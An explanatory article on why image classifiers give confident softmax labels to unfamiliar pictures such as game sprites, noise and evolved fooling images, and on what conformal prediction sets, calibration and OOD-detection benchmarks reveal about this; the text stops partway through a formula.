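# Overconfident image classifiers on unfamiliar images, and what conformal prediction sets do with them

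## Image classifiers, softmax confidence and prediction sets

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture a label from a fixed list. Most current classifiers are neural networks trained on labelled photographs. The best-known list comes from ImageNet 2012, a collection of about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, such as beagles, violins and jellyfish. The list has no entry for "something else", and a network with 1,000 outputs has no built-in way to return no label.

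Suppose someone gives such a network a sprite, a small flat picture of a character or object in a video game. This one shows an invented creature, round and blue with six stubby legs. None of the 1,000 labels is right, but the network still returns one, perhaps "jellyfish", along with a number that most people would read as its confidence. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives a more everyday example, in which users upload selfies to a food classifier and it sorts them into kinds of food. Such classifiers rely on the closed-world assumption, which is that the pictures they receive in use come from the same distribution as the training pictures.

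Conformal prediction is a statistical procedure that replaces the single label with a set of labels, with a guarantee about how often the set contains the right one. The set can be empty. An empty set could mean that the image fits none of the labels the network knows, which would be the right answer for the sprite. Whether it does mean that depends on how the network computes its confidence scores and on what the guarantee assumes.

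### From pixels to a confidence

Much of the work on this subject uses convolutional networks. The first layer slides small grids of weights across the picture and, at each position, multiplies the pixels by the weights and adds up the products. One grid might give high sums at vertical edges, another at patches of green. The network applies a simple nonlinear function to these sums, and the next layer processes the results in the same way. Later layers respond to larger patterns, such as fur or a wheel. The final result is a list of numbers called the picture's features.

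The last layer turns the features into one raw score per class, the logit. The logit for class k is a weighted sum of the features, with weights that belong to that class, plus a constant. Logits can be of any size, positive or negative. The softmax function then turns them into positive numbers that sum to 1:

p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_K))

where z_k is the logit of class k and K is the number of classes. With three classes and logits of 5, 3 and 1, the softmax outputs are 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. The network's label is the class with the largest output, and the usual measure of its confidence is that largest output itself, the maximum softmax probability (MSP).

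Training adjusts the weights to raise the softmax output of the true label across the training photographs (strictly, to lower the average of its negative logarithm). These photographs all have a true label, so the objective does not cover pictures that have none.

### Calibration and novelty

If a network labels a familiar picture "jellyfish" with confidence 0.95, the meaning of that number depends on the network's calibration. A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, about 80 should be right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write the condition as P(Ŷ = Y | P̂ = p) = p for every p between 0 and 1, where Ŷ is the network's label, Y the true label and P̂ the confidence. To measure miscalibration, they sort the network's predictions into 15 bins by confidence and take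 the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of pictures in each bin.

"On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks" reports an expected calibration error (ECE) on ImageNet of 5.48% for ResNet-152 and 6.28% for DenseNet-161, two leading networks of the time. On CIFAR-100, a set of tiny photographs in 100 classes, a ResNet with 110 layers had an ECE of 16.53% and tended to be overconfident. The paper's explanation is that a large network soon labels almost every training image correctly, after which it can still reduce its training loss by raising its confidence. Temperature scaling, the simplest remedy tested, worked best. It divides all the logits by one number T, which the user fits on held-out labelled images. This reduced the ECE of the two ImageNet networks to 1.86% and 1.99% without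 changing their accuracy, because the ranking of the labels stays the same.

It is no longer safe to say that neural networks in general are overconfident on familiar photographs. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) tested newer networks (ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT) on ImageNet and found them systematically underconfident. ConvNeXt labelled 86.2% of the photographs correctly, but its confidence was too low, which gave it an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.094. Temperature scaling reduced the ECE to 0.016.

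It would be a mistake, though, to conclude that a well-calibrated network is safe with the sprite. Calibration is a property of averages over a population of pictures that have right answers, and Guo and colleagues assume throughout that the training, validation and test images come from one distribution. On a population of invented creatures accuracy is 0 at every level of confidence, so the calibration error is simply the average confidence. No softmax classifier can bring that to zero, since the largest of 1,000 positive numbers that sum to 1 is at least 0.001. (And 0.001 would be a very good result.)

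A correction fitted on clean photographs may fail even under much milder changes. Hekler and colleagues also used ImageNet-C, which applies corruptions such as blur and noise to ImageNet photographs at five levels of severity. The corrupted images still belong to classes the model can choose. At levels 4 and 5, temperature scaling worsened EVA's calibration, raising its ECE by 0.018 and 0.034 compared with no correction.

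The invented creature requires novelty detection, which Yang and colleagues define as detecting test samples that do not fall into any training category. A network could be good at novelty detection and badly calibrated, or the reverse.

### Two sprites, two kinds of shift

The invented creature differs from an ImageNet photograph in two ways: it looks unlike the training images, and no known label is correct for it. A sprite of a recognisable beagle, drawn in a few hundred pixels with a black outline, differs only in the first way, because "beagle" is one of the known labels. This is covariate shift, where the image looks different from the training images but a known label still fits. The creature is a case of semantic shift, where no known label is correct.

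*ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2023) formally distinguishes covariate shift from semantic shift. Under covariate shift, the distribution of images changes, P_train(x) ≠ P_test(x), but the probability of each label given the image, P(y|x), does not. Under semantic shift, the training and test images share no labels. The paper also shows that the distinction can be unclear. If a classifier whose only classes are "dog" and "vehicle" is shown a cat, this is semantic shift by definition. But the network may have learned to separate animals from vehicles, in which case the cat is an unusual animal and "dog" is a fairly reasonable answer. An invented creature with fur and four legs raises the same difficulty for a classifier trained on ImageNet, which has many mammal classes. The clearest test cases are creatures that nobody would mistake for a stylised version of an ImageNet class.

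*Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats covariate and semantic shift as independent axes. The beagle sprite shifts only along the covariate axis, a photograph of an object missing from the list shifts only along the semantic axis, and the invented-creature sprite shifts along both. If a method flags the invented creature, the cause may be the creature itself or only the pixel art. The obvious check is whether the method also flags the beagle sprite. *COOkeD* (2025) uses "near-OOD" for test sets that differ from the training images only semantically, and "far-OOD" for sets that also have a large covariate shift, which makes them easier to distinguish from the training images.

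An image is out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from a different source than the training data, and in-distribution otherwise. Both sprites are OOD in this sense, but usage varies. *COOkeD* counts covariate-shifted images as in-distribution because the classifier should be able to label them. Yang, Zhou and Liu note in *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* that researchers agree on how to treat semantic shift but not covariate shift. A detection rate for "OOD images" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which kind of images were tested.

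### Split conformal prediction

Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and Glenn Shafer began developing conformal prediction in the late 1990s and presented it in their 2005 book, *Algorithmic Learning in a Random World*, according to *Conformal Prediction*, a glossary entry by the computer-vision company Ultralytics. The original method recomputes all its scores for every candidate label of every new picture, which takes a lot of computation when the scores come from a deep network. Split conformal prediction avoids this by holding some data back. *Uncertainty Sets for Image Classifiers using Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2020) traces the split version to work by Papadopoulos and others in 2002.

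1. Set aside n labelled images that the network never saw in training. These are the calibration set. Angelopoulos and Bates (2022), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, give 500 as a typical number.
2. Choose a nonconformity score s(x, y), a number that is high when label y fits image x badly, and compute it for each calibration image with its true label.
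3. Choose the miscoverage level α, the share of missed true labels that is tolerable, such as 0.1. Sort the n scores and take the ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉-th smallest as the threshold q̂ (the brackets mean rounding up).
4. For a new image, compute the score of every label on the list. The prediction set consists of the labels that score at or below q̂.

The simplest score for a classifier is 1 minus the softmax output of the label. The resulting method is called LAC, after *Least Ambiguous Set-Valued Classifiers with Bounded Error Levels* (2016). A LAC set contains exactly the labels whose softmax output is at least 1 − q̂, so the calibration step finds a cut-off on the softmax outputs. "Least ambiguous" means that, if the softmax outputs are accurate estimates of the true probabilities, LAC gives the smallest sets on average among all set-valued classifiers that reach the desired coverage.

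A toy calibration with made-up numbers shows the arithmetic. Take n = 9 photographs and α = 0.2. The network's softmax outputs for the nine true labels are 0.98, 0.95, 0.91, 0.88, 0.80, 0.72, 0.61, 0.45 and 0.12, and the LAC scores are therefore 0.02, 0.05, 0.09, 0.12, 0.20, 0.28, 0.39, 0.55 and 0.88. Since (9+1)(1−0.2) = 8, the threshold is the eighth smallest score, 0.55, and the cut-off on the softmax outputs is 0.45. Four new pictures then arrive:

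| New picture | Largest softmax outputs | Prediction set |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clear photograph of a fox squirrel | fox squirrel 0.97 | {fox squirrel} |
| Photograph of a stringed instrument, half hidden | violin 0.50, cello 0.47 | {violin, cello} |
| Very dark photograph | beagle 0.31, fox squirrel 0.22 | empty |
| Sprite of the invented creature | jellyfish 0.93 | {jellyfish} |

The choice of α matters a good deal here. With α = 0.1 the threshold is the ninth smallest score, 0.88, the cut-off drops to 0.12, and the dark photograph gets a set with at least two labels. With α = 0.05 the rule asks for the tenth smallest of nine scores. There isn't one, so the threshold counts as infinite and every set contains all 1,000 labels. (A tolerance of 0.1 needs at least nine calibration images, and 0.05 needs at least 19.)

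### What the guarantee covers

Coverage is the share of images whose prediction set contains the true label. The guarantee is that, for a new image X with true label Y and prediction set C(X),

P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α

and, if no two scores tie, the probability is also at most 1 − α + 1/(n+1). With 500 calibration images and α = 0.1 it therefore lies between 0.900 and 0.902.

Suppose the new image's score for its true label is ranked together with the n calibration scores. If the new image and the calibration images are drawn at random from the same source, that score is equally likely to take any of the n+1 places. The set includes the true label exactly when its score ranks among the first k, where k is the ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉ of step 3. This happens with probability k/(n+1), which is at least 1 − α and equals 8/10 in the toy example.

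This argument does not require an accurate network. Angelopoulos and Bates point out that the guarantee holds even if the scores are random noise, in which case the sets are random samples of the label list, large enough to contain the true label at the required rate. Whether a valid set is also useful depends on the score.

The coverage guarantee is an average over images (and over draws of the calibration set). If half of all photographs are easy and their sets contain the true label 98% of the time, the sets for the hard half can contain it only 82% of the time and the average is still 90%. According to Angelopoulos and Bates, LAC tends to cover easy images too often and hard ones too rarely, which is one motive for alternatives such as the APS family of scores.

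The other assumption is exchangeability, which means that reordering the calibration and test examples would not change their joint distribution. *Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification* (2025) stresses that this is weaker than the usual assumption of independent draws from one distribution. Photographs dealt from a single shuffled pile are exchangeable but not independent, because each one dealt changes what remains. Nine photographs followed by a sprite are not exchangeable if sprites appear only after calibration. Anyone who saw the ten pictures could tell which came last, so the step that relies on equally likely places in the ranking fails.

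One can still measure coverage for images like the beagle sprite by collecting many of them and counting how often the prediction set contains the right breed, although nothing guarantees that the result will be 90%. The invented creature has no true label Y, so no set can contain the right answer, whether the set is {jellyfish}, empty or all 1,000 labels. A coverage figure for such images would therefore be meaningless. An experimenter can report how often the sets are empty and how large the others are, but has to argue separately about what those numbers mean.

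### What a user might read into a set

Large sets are the easiest to interpret. Angelopoulos and Bates describe a prediction set as the plausible classes for an image, and its size as an indicator of the model's certainty. A set of 40 labels therefore suggests that the image is ambiguous or hard to classify.

The 90% coverage rate is calculated over prediction sets of all sizes, so it isn't the probability that the label in a one-label set is correct, even though such a set looks like an identification. Suppose a classifier returns one label for 95% of photographs and an empty set for the other 5%. An empty set always misses the true label, so the one-label sets must be right about 94.7% of the time to reach 90% coverage overall. The one-label set for the sprite in the table is wrong.

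Researchers disagree about how to treat empty prediction sets. *Least Ambiguous Set-Valued Classifiers* calls the region of images that get no label the null region and offers two ways to eliminate it. One gives those images the label an ordinary classifier would choose. The other loosens the thresholds step by step, adding as little ambiguity as possible, until every image has at least one label. In *Cautious Deep Learning*, Hechtlinger, Póczos and Wasserman (2019) instead treat the empty set as a feature, meaning "I don't know". They interpret a large set as a sign that many labels are consistent with the image, and an empty set as a sign that the image does not resemble the training data. This interpretation has some justification because they build their sets from an estimate of how densely each class's training images lie around the new one, not from softmax outputs.

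LAC uses only the softmax outputs. Its set is empty when the largest output is below the cut-off, so it can flag the invented creature only if the network's confidence is low. If the network assigns 0.93 to "jellyfish", the set will include that label under any cut-off up to 0.93, and it will be the only label if the cut-off is also above 0.07.

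## Confident labels on noise, patterns and game sprites

The direct way to measure a trained network's confidence on unfamiliar images is to show it images from outside its classes and read the softmax outputs. Researchers have tested networks this way with evolved patterns, random noise and drawings, and one of them used pictures from video games.

### Images evolved to get a confident label

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, gave the best-known demonstration. Their main network was AlexNet, an early convolutional network for ImageNet whose first choice is wrong for 42.6% of test photographs. They bred their images with an evolutionary algorithm that keeps one champion image per class. At each step the algorithm picks a champion at random, makes small random changes to it and shows the result to the network. If the changed image gets more confidence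 for some class than that class's current champion, it takes the champion's place. Nothing in this procedure rewards or punishes an image for how it looks to people. (The researchers had actually hoped that the images would turn out recognisable.)

The confidence depended heavily on how the algorithm built the images. In one version, it started from random noise and changed individual pixels. After 20,000 generations, the median confidence across the 1,000 classes was 21.59%, but for 45 classes the algorithm found an image unrecognisable to people that AlexNet assigned to the class with at least 99% confidence. In the other version, a small separate network computed each pixel's colour from its position, which tends to produce symmetry and repetition. These patterned images reached a median confidence of 88.11% after 5,000 generations. With the cut-off of 0.45 from the toy calibration, an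 image with that confidence would get a one-label set.

The patterned images do share some features with their assigned classes. The "baseball" image has red stitching on a white background, and the "starfish" image has the orange of a starfish and the blue of water. When Nguyen and colleagues erased some copies of a repeated element, the classifier's confidence often fell a little. They think an image needs only features that distinguish a class from the others, and can lack the rest of what a typical member has. A sprite could also get a confident label if it happened to have such a feature.

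To test how far these images depend on the particular network, Nguyen and colleagues evolved patterns on one ImageNet network and showed them to a second that differed only in its random starting weights. The two networks gave the same label to 64.4% of the images, but both were at least 99% confident for only 6.1%. AlexNet and GoogLeNet, which differ in design, gave the same label to about a fifth of the images.

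Separately trained networks tend to disagree about unfamiliar images, so Google PAIR's *From Confidently Incorrect Models to Humble Ensembles* recommends averaging the outputs of several networks. The interactive article uses this to guard against errors such as a digit classifier labelling a shoe "2" with 100% confidence. But when Nguyen and colleagues evolved images to fool the average of three networks, that average still reached at least 90% confidence for 231 of the 1,000 classes.

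### Repeats on newer networks

In *SPOOF*, Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025) repeated both experiments on AlexNet and two later networks. ResNet-50 is a deeper convolutional network, and ViT-B/16 is a transformer that cuts the picture into square patches and relates every patch to every other. They also added a simpler attack, which starts from a black canvas and changes one colour value of one pixel at a time. It makes 50,000 attempts per class and keeps a change if it raises the confidence for the target class. The table gives median confidence across the 1,000 classes, with the two older attacks at their original settings.

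| Network | Evolved noise | Evolved patterns | Single-pixel changes to a black canvas | Pixels changed on the canvas |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlexNet | 25.89% | 90.81% | 96.85% | 2.35% |
| ResNet-50 | 28.67% | 51.62% | 98.02% | 1.25% |
| ViT-B/16 | 95.08% | 79.48% | 99.61% | 3.62% |

The AlexNet figures are close to the original ones. ResNet-50 was the hardest to fool with evolved images, and the transformer was by far the easiest to fool with noise, so newer designs were not consistently harder to fool. But all three designs were several years old in 2025, so the experiment doesn't show how the best current classifiers behave.

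*SPOOK* (Gupta, Pandya and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by largely the same group, tested two more recent networks, OpenCLIP and DINOv3. These turn an image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, which users can compare with a stored embedding for each class. The search started from a white canvas and changed under 1% of the colour values on average. It made the intended class the closest of 1,000 for 94.1% of classes in OpenCLIP and 85.8% in DINOv3. In OpenCLIP, these nearly blank images were on average closer to the class description than real photographs were (a cosine similarity of 0.331 against 0.267). Blank canvases and randomly scattered pixels did not have this effect. These results are based on similarity scores, not softmax confidences, so they can't go into the table above, but they are evidence that the problem did not disappear with older networks.

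One remedy is to give the network the missing "something else" class. Nguyen and colleagues trained a new ImageNet network with a 1,001st class of 9,000 fooling images, and the median confidence for newly evolved patterns fell from 88.1% to 11.7%. The same remedy failed for a network that classifies handwritten digits, even after 15 rounds of evolving new images and retraining. Gupta, Adami and Dolson got a much smaller benefit on AlexNet, where the median for patterns fell from 90.81% to 83.97%. When they retrained ResNet-50, the median confidence for evolved noise dropped to 2.60%, but the single-pixel attack still reached 99.72% with three times as many attempts. An extra class seems to help mostly against the kinds of images it was trained on.

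All of these images came from a search for confident labels, so they can't show how often an unfamiliar picture gets one. A single image of static with 99% confidence for a class is still enough to refute the claim that high confidence implies a recognisable object. The single-pixel attack fooled ViT-B/16 for 100% of classes, but that figure is a success rate for the search. The creature with six stubby legs is different because nobody adjusted the drawing to raise the "jellyfish" output.

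### Random noise, without a search

Random noise avoids the selection problem because a researcher can draw thousands of noise images and average over all of them. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, did this with a small fully connected network for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and two 40-layer residual networks, one each for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which are sets of tiny photographs with 10 and 100 classes. The base rates they report imply about 10,000 noise images per network.

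With Gaussian noise, where each pixel value is a random draw from a normal distribution, the average confidence was 91% for the digit network and 77% for each of the other two. The CIFAR-100 result is the most striking. A network with no preference among 100 classes would give each of them 1%, and this network's average confidence on real photographs that it got wrong was 66%, lower than on static. (Noise can still get less confidence than familiar images do, which is what matters for detection.)

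These averages vary widely with the network and the type of noise. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) made half of their noise images by shuffling the pixels of training images and half by drawing pixel values uniformly at random. They then blurred the images and stretched the contrast back to the full range. Their convolutional digit network had an average confidence of 0.46 on this noise, about half the average Hendrycks and Gimpel found for theirs. The averages were 0.61 for the network trained on CIFAR-100, 0.72 for the one trained on SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and 0.83 for the one trained on CIFAR-10.

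Hein and colleagues searched the neighbourhood of each noise image for a more confident one, changing each pixel value by at most 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The average confidence rose to 1.000 for all four networks. On the digit network, the same starting images averaged 0.46 before the search, so the 1.000 figure doesn't show how the network treats ordinary noise. They also multiplied uniform noise by a constant large enough to push the confidence to 99.9%, then clipped the values to the valid range. Each network still gave more than 95% confidence to at least 98.7% of the clipped images.

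Training networks on noise removes their overconfidence on noise of the same kind. Hein and colleagues trained a second set of networks to spread their confidence evenly over all classes on such images, and average confidence in the top class fell to 0.10 with 10 classes and 0.01 with 100, the lowest values possible. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, however, searching near the noise images for ones labelled more confidently still raised these networks' confidence to 0.985.

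Some networks assign low confidence to noise without any special training. When Hechtlinger and colleagues showed 100 random noise images to Inception-v4, an ImageNet network, the top label was "kite", with an average confidence of only 0.0836. By comparison, a photograph of a boxing match, a sport missing from the label list, got "volleyball" at 0.38. AlexNet's median confidence on evolved noise was also low, and even 20,000 generations of search did not produce high confidence for most classes.

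Static is also a poor stand-in for a sprite, which has an outline, coloured areas and often eyes. In those respects a sprite is more like the evolved patterns, though nobody optimised it to get a confident label.

### Drawings and pictures from games

There seems to be no published measurement of an ImageNet or CIFAR classifier's confidence on a collection of game sprites. Studies that use Pokémon images tend to train on them. In *Who is that Neural Network?*, Soares (2017) built a convolutional classifier for the sprites, and *SR-OOD* (2023) treats a Pokémon dataset as the familiar data and uses CIFAR-100 and house numbers as the unfamiliar images.

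The closest thing to a test on sprites is a blog post, *Video Games in the Eyes of Deep Neural Networks* (Shaker, 2017). Shaker fed game images to VGG-16, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, and showed the five most probable labels for some of them. The network labelled a treasure box as garbage and a two-dimensional character with a balloon-shaped head as a balloon, errors that Shaker describes as confident. It also recognised many of the images, especially realistic ones from games with high-quality graphics. Shaker chose the examples because they were fun to look at, so they can't be used to estimate how often the network is wrong.

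The two errors also differ in kind. ImageNet has a class for chests, so the treasure box has a correct label and is a case of covariate shift. The balloon-headed character probably has no correct label, and Shaker suggests that a person without context might have made the same mistake. Larger test sets also mix the two kinds of image. *In or Out?* (2023) found that in some collections used as unfamiliar test images for ImageNet networks, more than half of the pictures contain an object from a known class, so a confident label on such a picture may be right.

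Piekniewski (2016), in *can a deep net see a cat*, reports confidences for drawings, which have outlines and bare backgrounds like those of sprites. He drew four cats, from an abstract outline to a shaded sketch, and made a fifth image by inverting the best one to white on black. VGG-16 labelled the best sketch "Egyptian cat", but with a confidence of 0.05. ResNet-50 labelled the same sketch "dalmatian" at 0.74 and the inverted version "jaguar" at 0.28. With the toy cut-off of 0.45, a conformal set for ResNet-50 would be {dalmatian} for the black-on-white cat and empty for the white-on-black one. Neither set is what a user would want, because ImageNet has several domestic cat classes and both sets omit them all, and the difference between the sets has nothing to do with novelty.

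Piekniewski attributes the errors to the networks' reliance on texture. He cut a photograph of a cat into pieces and rearranged them, and ResNet-50 still labeled the result "tabby" with 91% confidence, while no intact sketch got more than 5% for any kind of cat. Five drawings by one person are very weak evidence for that explanation, but they show that two standard networks can differ greatly in confidence on the same unfamiliar picture, with 5% from one and 74% from the other.

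### Getting a sprite into the network

A sprite has to be changed before a classifier can process it, starting with its size, and each change involves a choice that could affect the classifier's confidence. According to *Pokémon sprite*, a page in the fan-written encyclopedia Bulbapedia, sprites in the first two generations of games measure 40×40, 48×48 or 56×56 pixels, and front views in the third generation measure 64×64. ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 normally take 224×224-pixel images, so a sprite has to be enlarged, unlike a photograph, which usually has to be shrunk.

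The simplest way to enlarge a sprite to 224 pixels is to copy each pixel into a square block. A 56-pixel sprite fits exactly, with 4×4 blocks. A 40-pixel sprite needs a factor of 5.6, so some blocks are five pixels wide and others six. Interpolation instead blends neighbouring colours, which softens hard edges. Many standard ImageNet pipelines also enlarge the picture to 256 pixels, then keep only the central 224. On a 56-pixel sprite, this cuts three and a half sprite pixels from every side, which could easily include the creature's feet. Networks for CIFAR take 32×32 images, so the sprite has to shrink, and an outline one pixel wide may blur or disappear.

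The software often has to add a background colour to a sprite, because the file marks the area around the figure as transparent, using a fourth number per pixel, and the network accepts only red, green and blue. If the software just drops the fourth number, the colours stored under the transparent area become visible, and these are often black. Piekniewski's inverted cat suggests that the background colour may affect the result, although inverting a drawing changes its lines as well as its background. The amount of background also varies. Soares found sprites from 40 to 96 pixels wide across the games, and the oldest ones seemed to fill more of their frame.

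Sprites keep their flat colours and hard edges whatever the user chooses. The early sprites use two bits per pixel, which allows at most four colours. A grid of weights that responds to edges gives the same weak response throughout a flat area, without the fine variation that fur or grass would produce. At the outline, the colour changes in a single step. Block enlargement turns a diagonal line into a staircase of horizontal and vertical edges several pixels long, which is rare in photographs. Interpolation softens the staircase but adds blur, and the flat areas stay flat.

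One sprite can therefore produce a dozen different inputs, and a reported confidence of 0.93 for "jellyfish" would mean little without the enlargement method, crop and background colour. A useful control would be to reduce photographs of known classes to 56×56 pixels and four colours, place them on the same background and enlarge them in the same way. If the network's confidence on these changed as much as it did on the sprites, the processing alone would be enough to explain the change.

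## How well softmax confidence separates familiar from unfamiliar images

Evolved patterns and balloon-headed characters show that a network can be confident about an unfamiliar picture, but not how often this happens. To measure the rate, researchers take a network trained on one dataset and record its maximum softmax probability (MSP) for each of that dataset's test images. They do the same for images from a second dataset, which should share no classes with the first, and compare the two lists. If the unfamiliar images always got lower values, a user could put a cut-off between the two groups and reject every image below it. This depends only on the order of the values, so a network that is overconfident about every image could still separate the two groups perfectly.

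### AUROC and FPR95

The usual summary of such a comparison is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen in-distribution image gets a higher MSP than a randomly chosen OOD image. An uninformative score has an AUROC of 50%, and one that separates the two groups perfectly has 100%.

FPR95, the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate, measures performance at a single cut-off. The user sets the cut-off to accept 95% of the in-distribution images, and FPR95 is the share of OOD images that it also accepts, so lower is better. The following example uses made-up numbers to show how the two measures relate.

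| Images | MSP |
| --- | --- |
| 20 photographs of known classes | 0.99, 0.99, 0.98, 0.98, 0.97, 0.97, 0.96, 0.95, 0.94, 0.92, 0.90, 0.88, 0.85, 0.82, 0.78, 0.71, 0.64, 0.55, 0.42, 0.30 |
| 4 sprites of invented creatures | 0.93, 0.60, 0.45, 0.20 |

To accept 19 of the 20 photographs, the cut-off has to be 0.42. Three of the four sprites also reach 0.42, so FPR95 is 75%. The AUROC is the share of the 80 possible sprite-photograph pairs in which the photograph has the higher MSP. This is true of 9 pairs with the 0.93 sprite, 17 with the 0.60 sprite, 18 with the 0.45 sprite and all 20 with the 0.20 sprite, which makes 64 pairs and an AUROC of 80%. Hendrycks and Gimpel give a rough scale, which they call debatable, that puts 80% at the bottom of "good", but a user who keeps 95% of the photographs would still let in three of the four sprites.

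Some papers treat the OOD images as the positive class. FPR95 is then the share of in-distribution images rejected when the cut-off rejects 95% of the OOD images. In the example, rejecting at least 95% of four sprites means rejecting all four, so the cut-off has to be above 0.93. This also rejects 11 of the 20 photographs, so FPR95 is 55% instead of 75%. The AUROC is 80% either way, which makes it safer to compare across papers.

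Neither measure depends on how common unfamiliar images are, but the share of rejected images that are unfamiliar does. Suppose 100 of 10,000 uploads are sprites and the rest are photographs. At the rates in the example, the cut-off rejects 25 sprites and about 495 photographs, so only about 5% of the rejected images are sprites.

### The original baseline

In 2016, Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed using the maximum softmax probability (MSP) to detect unfamiliar images, and later work uses it as a baseline. Their CIFAR-10 network reached an AUROC of 95% against SUN, a collection of photographs of scenes, and 97% against Gaussian noise. Their CIFAR-100 network reached 91% against SUN and 88% against noise. Their digit network reached 96% against handwritten characters from other alphabets, but only 85% against letters in printed typefaces.

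These figures are far better than chance, even though the networks are highly confident on noise. The CIFAR-10 network's confidence averaged 77% on noise images, but in pairs of one real test photograph and one noise image, it was more confident on the photograph 97% of the time.

The same networks also tended to give a lower maximum softmax probability (MSP) to familiar photographs that they labelled wrongly. MSP separated correct from incorrect labels with an AUROC of 93% on CIFAR-10 and 87% on CIFAR-100, about as well as it separated photographs from scenes or noise. A user who rejects images below an MSP cut-off will therefore reject difficult familiar photographs along with unfamiliar images, and can't distinguish the two by MSP alone.

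### Near and far test sets in OpenOOD

OpenOOD is a software package and benchmark that runs detection methods on the same networks and test images. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) compared about 40 methods and divided the unfamiliar images into near-OOD and far-OOD groups. The table gives the average AUROC of MSP in each group. ImageNet-200 is a 200-class subset of ImageNet.

| Training data | Network | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
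| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 88.03% | 90.73% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 80.27% | 77.76% |
| ImageNet-200 | ResNet-18 | 83.34% | 90.13% |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | ResNet-50 | 76.02% | 85.23% |

With the full label list, the classifier was more confident on the unfamiliar image than on the familiar one in about 24% of near pairs and 15% of far pairs. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports slightly better results for MSP on the same five test sets with another ResNet-50. On the far sets, its AUROC was 91.70% for iNaturalist (plants), 88.94% for OpenImage-O (a varied collection of photographs) and 87.21% for Textures. On the near sets, it was 82.05% for NINCO and 73.2% for SSB-hard (the unused ImageNet classes closest in meaning to the 1,000 known ones).

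For the CIFAR networks, Zhang and colleagues sorted the test sets into near and far groups by content. ImageNet's 1,000 classes are too varied for that, so they sorted its test sets by how well detectors did on them. The lower near-OOD score on ImageNet therefore partly follows from how the groups were defined. This circularity doesn't affect the CIFAR-100 row, where the far group was slightly harder to detect even though its digits, house numbers, textures and scenes look very different from the training images.

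More elaborate scores help mainly with far-OOD images. ASH, the best of them on ResNet-50 in this comparison, removes or changes some of the network's internal activations before computing a score. It raised the far-OOD AUROC to 95.74%, but the near-OOD AUROC only to 78.17%.

The sprite of the invented creature would presumably count as far-OOD. But all three far-OOD sets for ImageNet contain only photographs, so 85% is at best a rough guide to how ResNet-50 would handle pixel art.

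### Images selected for high confidence

In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) designed ImageNet-O to be hard for detectors of unfamiliar images. They started with the larger ImageNet database of about 22,000 classes, removed the 1,000 standard ones, and kept images that a ResNet-50 assigned to a standard class with high confidence. They then picked 2,000 clear images by hand. One example is a Tyrannosaurus, which resembles ImageNet's triceratops class. Because the photographs come from the same collection process as the familiar ones, differences in style give a detector little help.

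The results use a different measure, the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR). Precision is the share of flagged images that are OOD, and the AUPR summarises it over all cut-offs. A random score has an AUPR equal to the share of OOD images in the test, here 16.67%. With MSP as the score, ResNet-50 had an AUPR of 16.20%, slightly worse than random.

That number means little by itself, because Hendrycks and colleagues had selected the images to fool a ResNet-50. But AlexNet scored 15.44%, VGG-16 16.58% and DenseNet-121 16.11%, although none of them was used to select the images. Networks of different designs evidently tend to be overconfident about the same photographs. The larger ResNet-152 scored 18.0%, and the best network tested, a vision transformer called DeiT-base, scored 24.8%. ImageNet-O shows that MSP fails on many natural photographs, but like the evolved images, it can't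 show how common such photographs are.

### Known objects in the "unfamiliar" images

All these scores depend on the assumption that the unfamiliar test images contain no known class. To check this, *In or Out?* took 400 random images from each common test set for ImageNet and looked for objects from the 1,000 classes, leaving out unclear cases.

| Test set | Images with a known object |
| --- | --- |
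| Places | 59.5% |
| Species | 57.0% |
| SSB-easy | 53.4% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

Some of the overlap comes from the class lists, since Places has a class for hayfields and ImageNet has one for hay. The rest comes from objects that happen to appear in the images, such as a plate next to a table knife or a zebra among the pictures of stripes.

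These images make good networks look bad. In one of the paper's examples, a flying fox hangs in front of some oranges. A vision transformer recognises the oranges with high confidence, and the benchmark counts this as an error because the picture was supposed to be unfamiliar. ResNet-50 calls the animal a squirrel monkey, which is wrong, but its confidence is low enough for the benchmark to count the image as correctly rejected. (For both networks, the cut-off that accepts 95% of ImageNet test photographs was an MSP of 38%.)

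The effect on published scores is easy to estimate. If a share c of the test set contains known objects, the published AUROC is

AUROC_published = c × AUROC_known + (1 − c) × AUROC_clean

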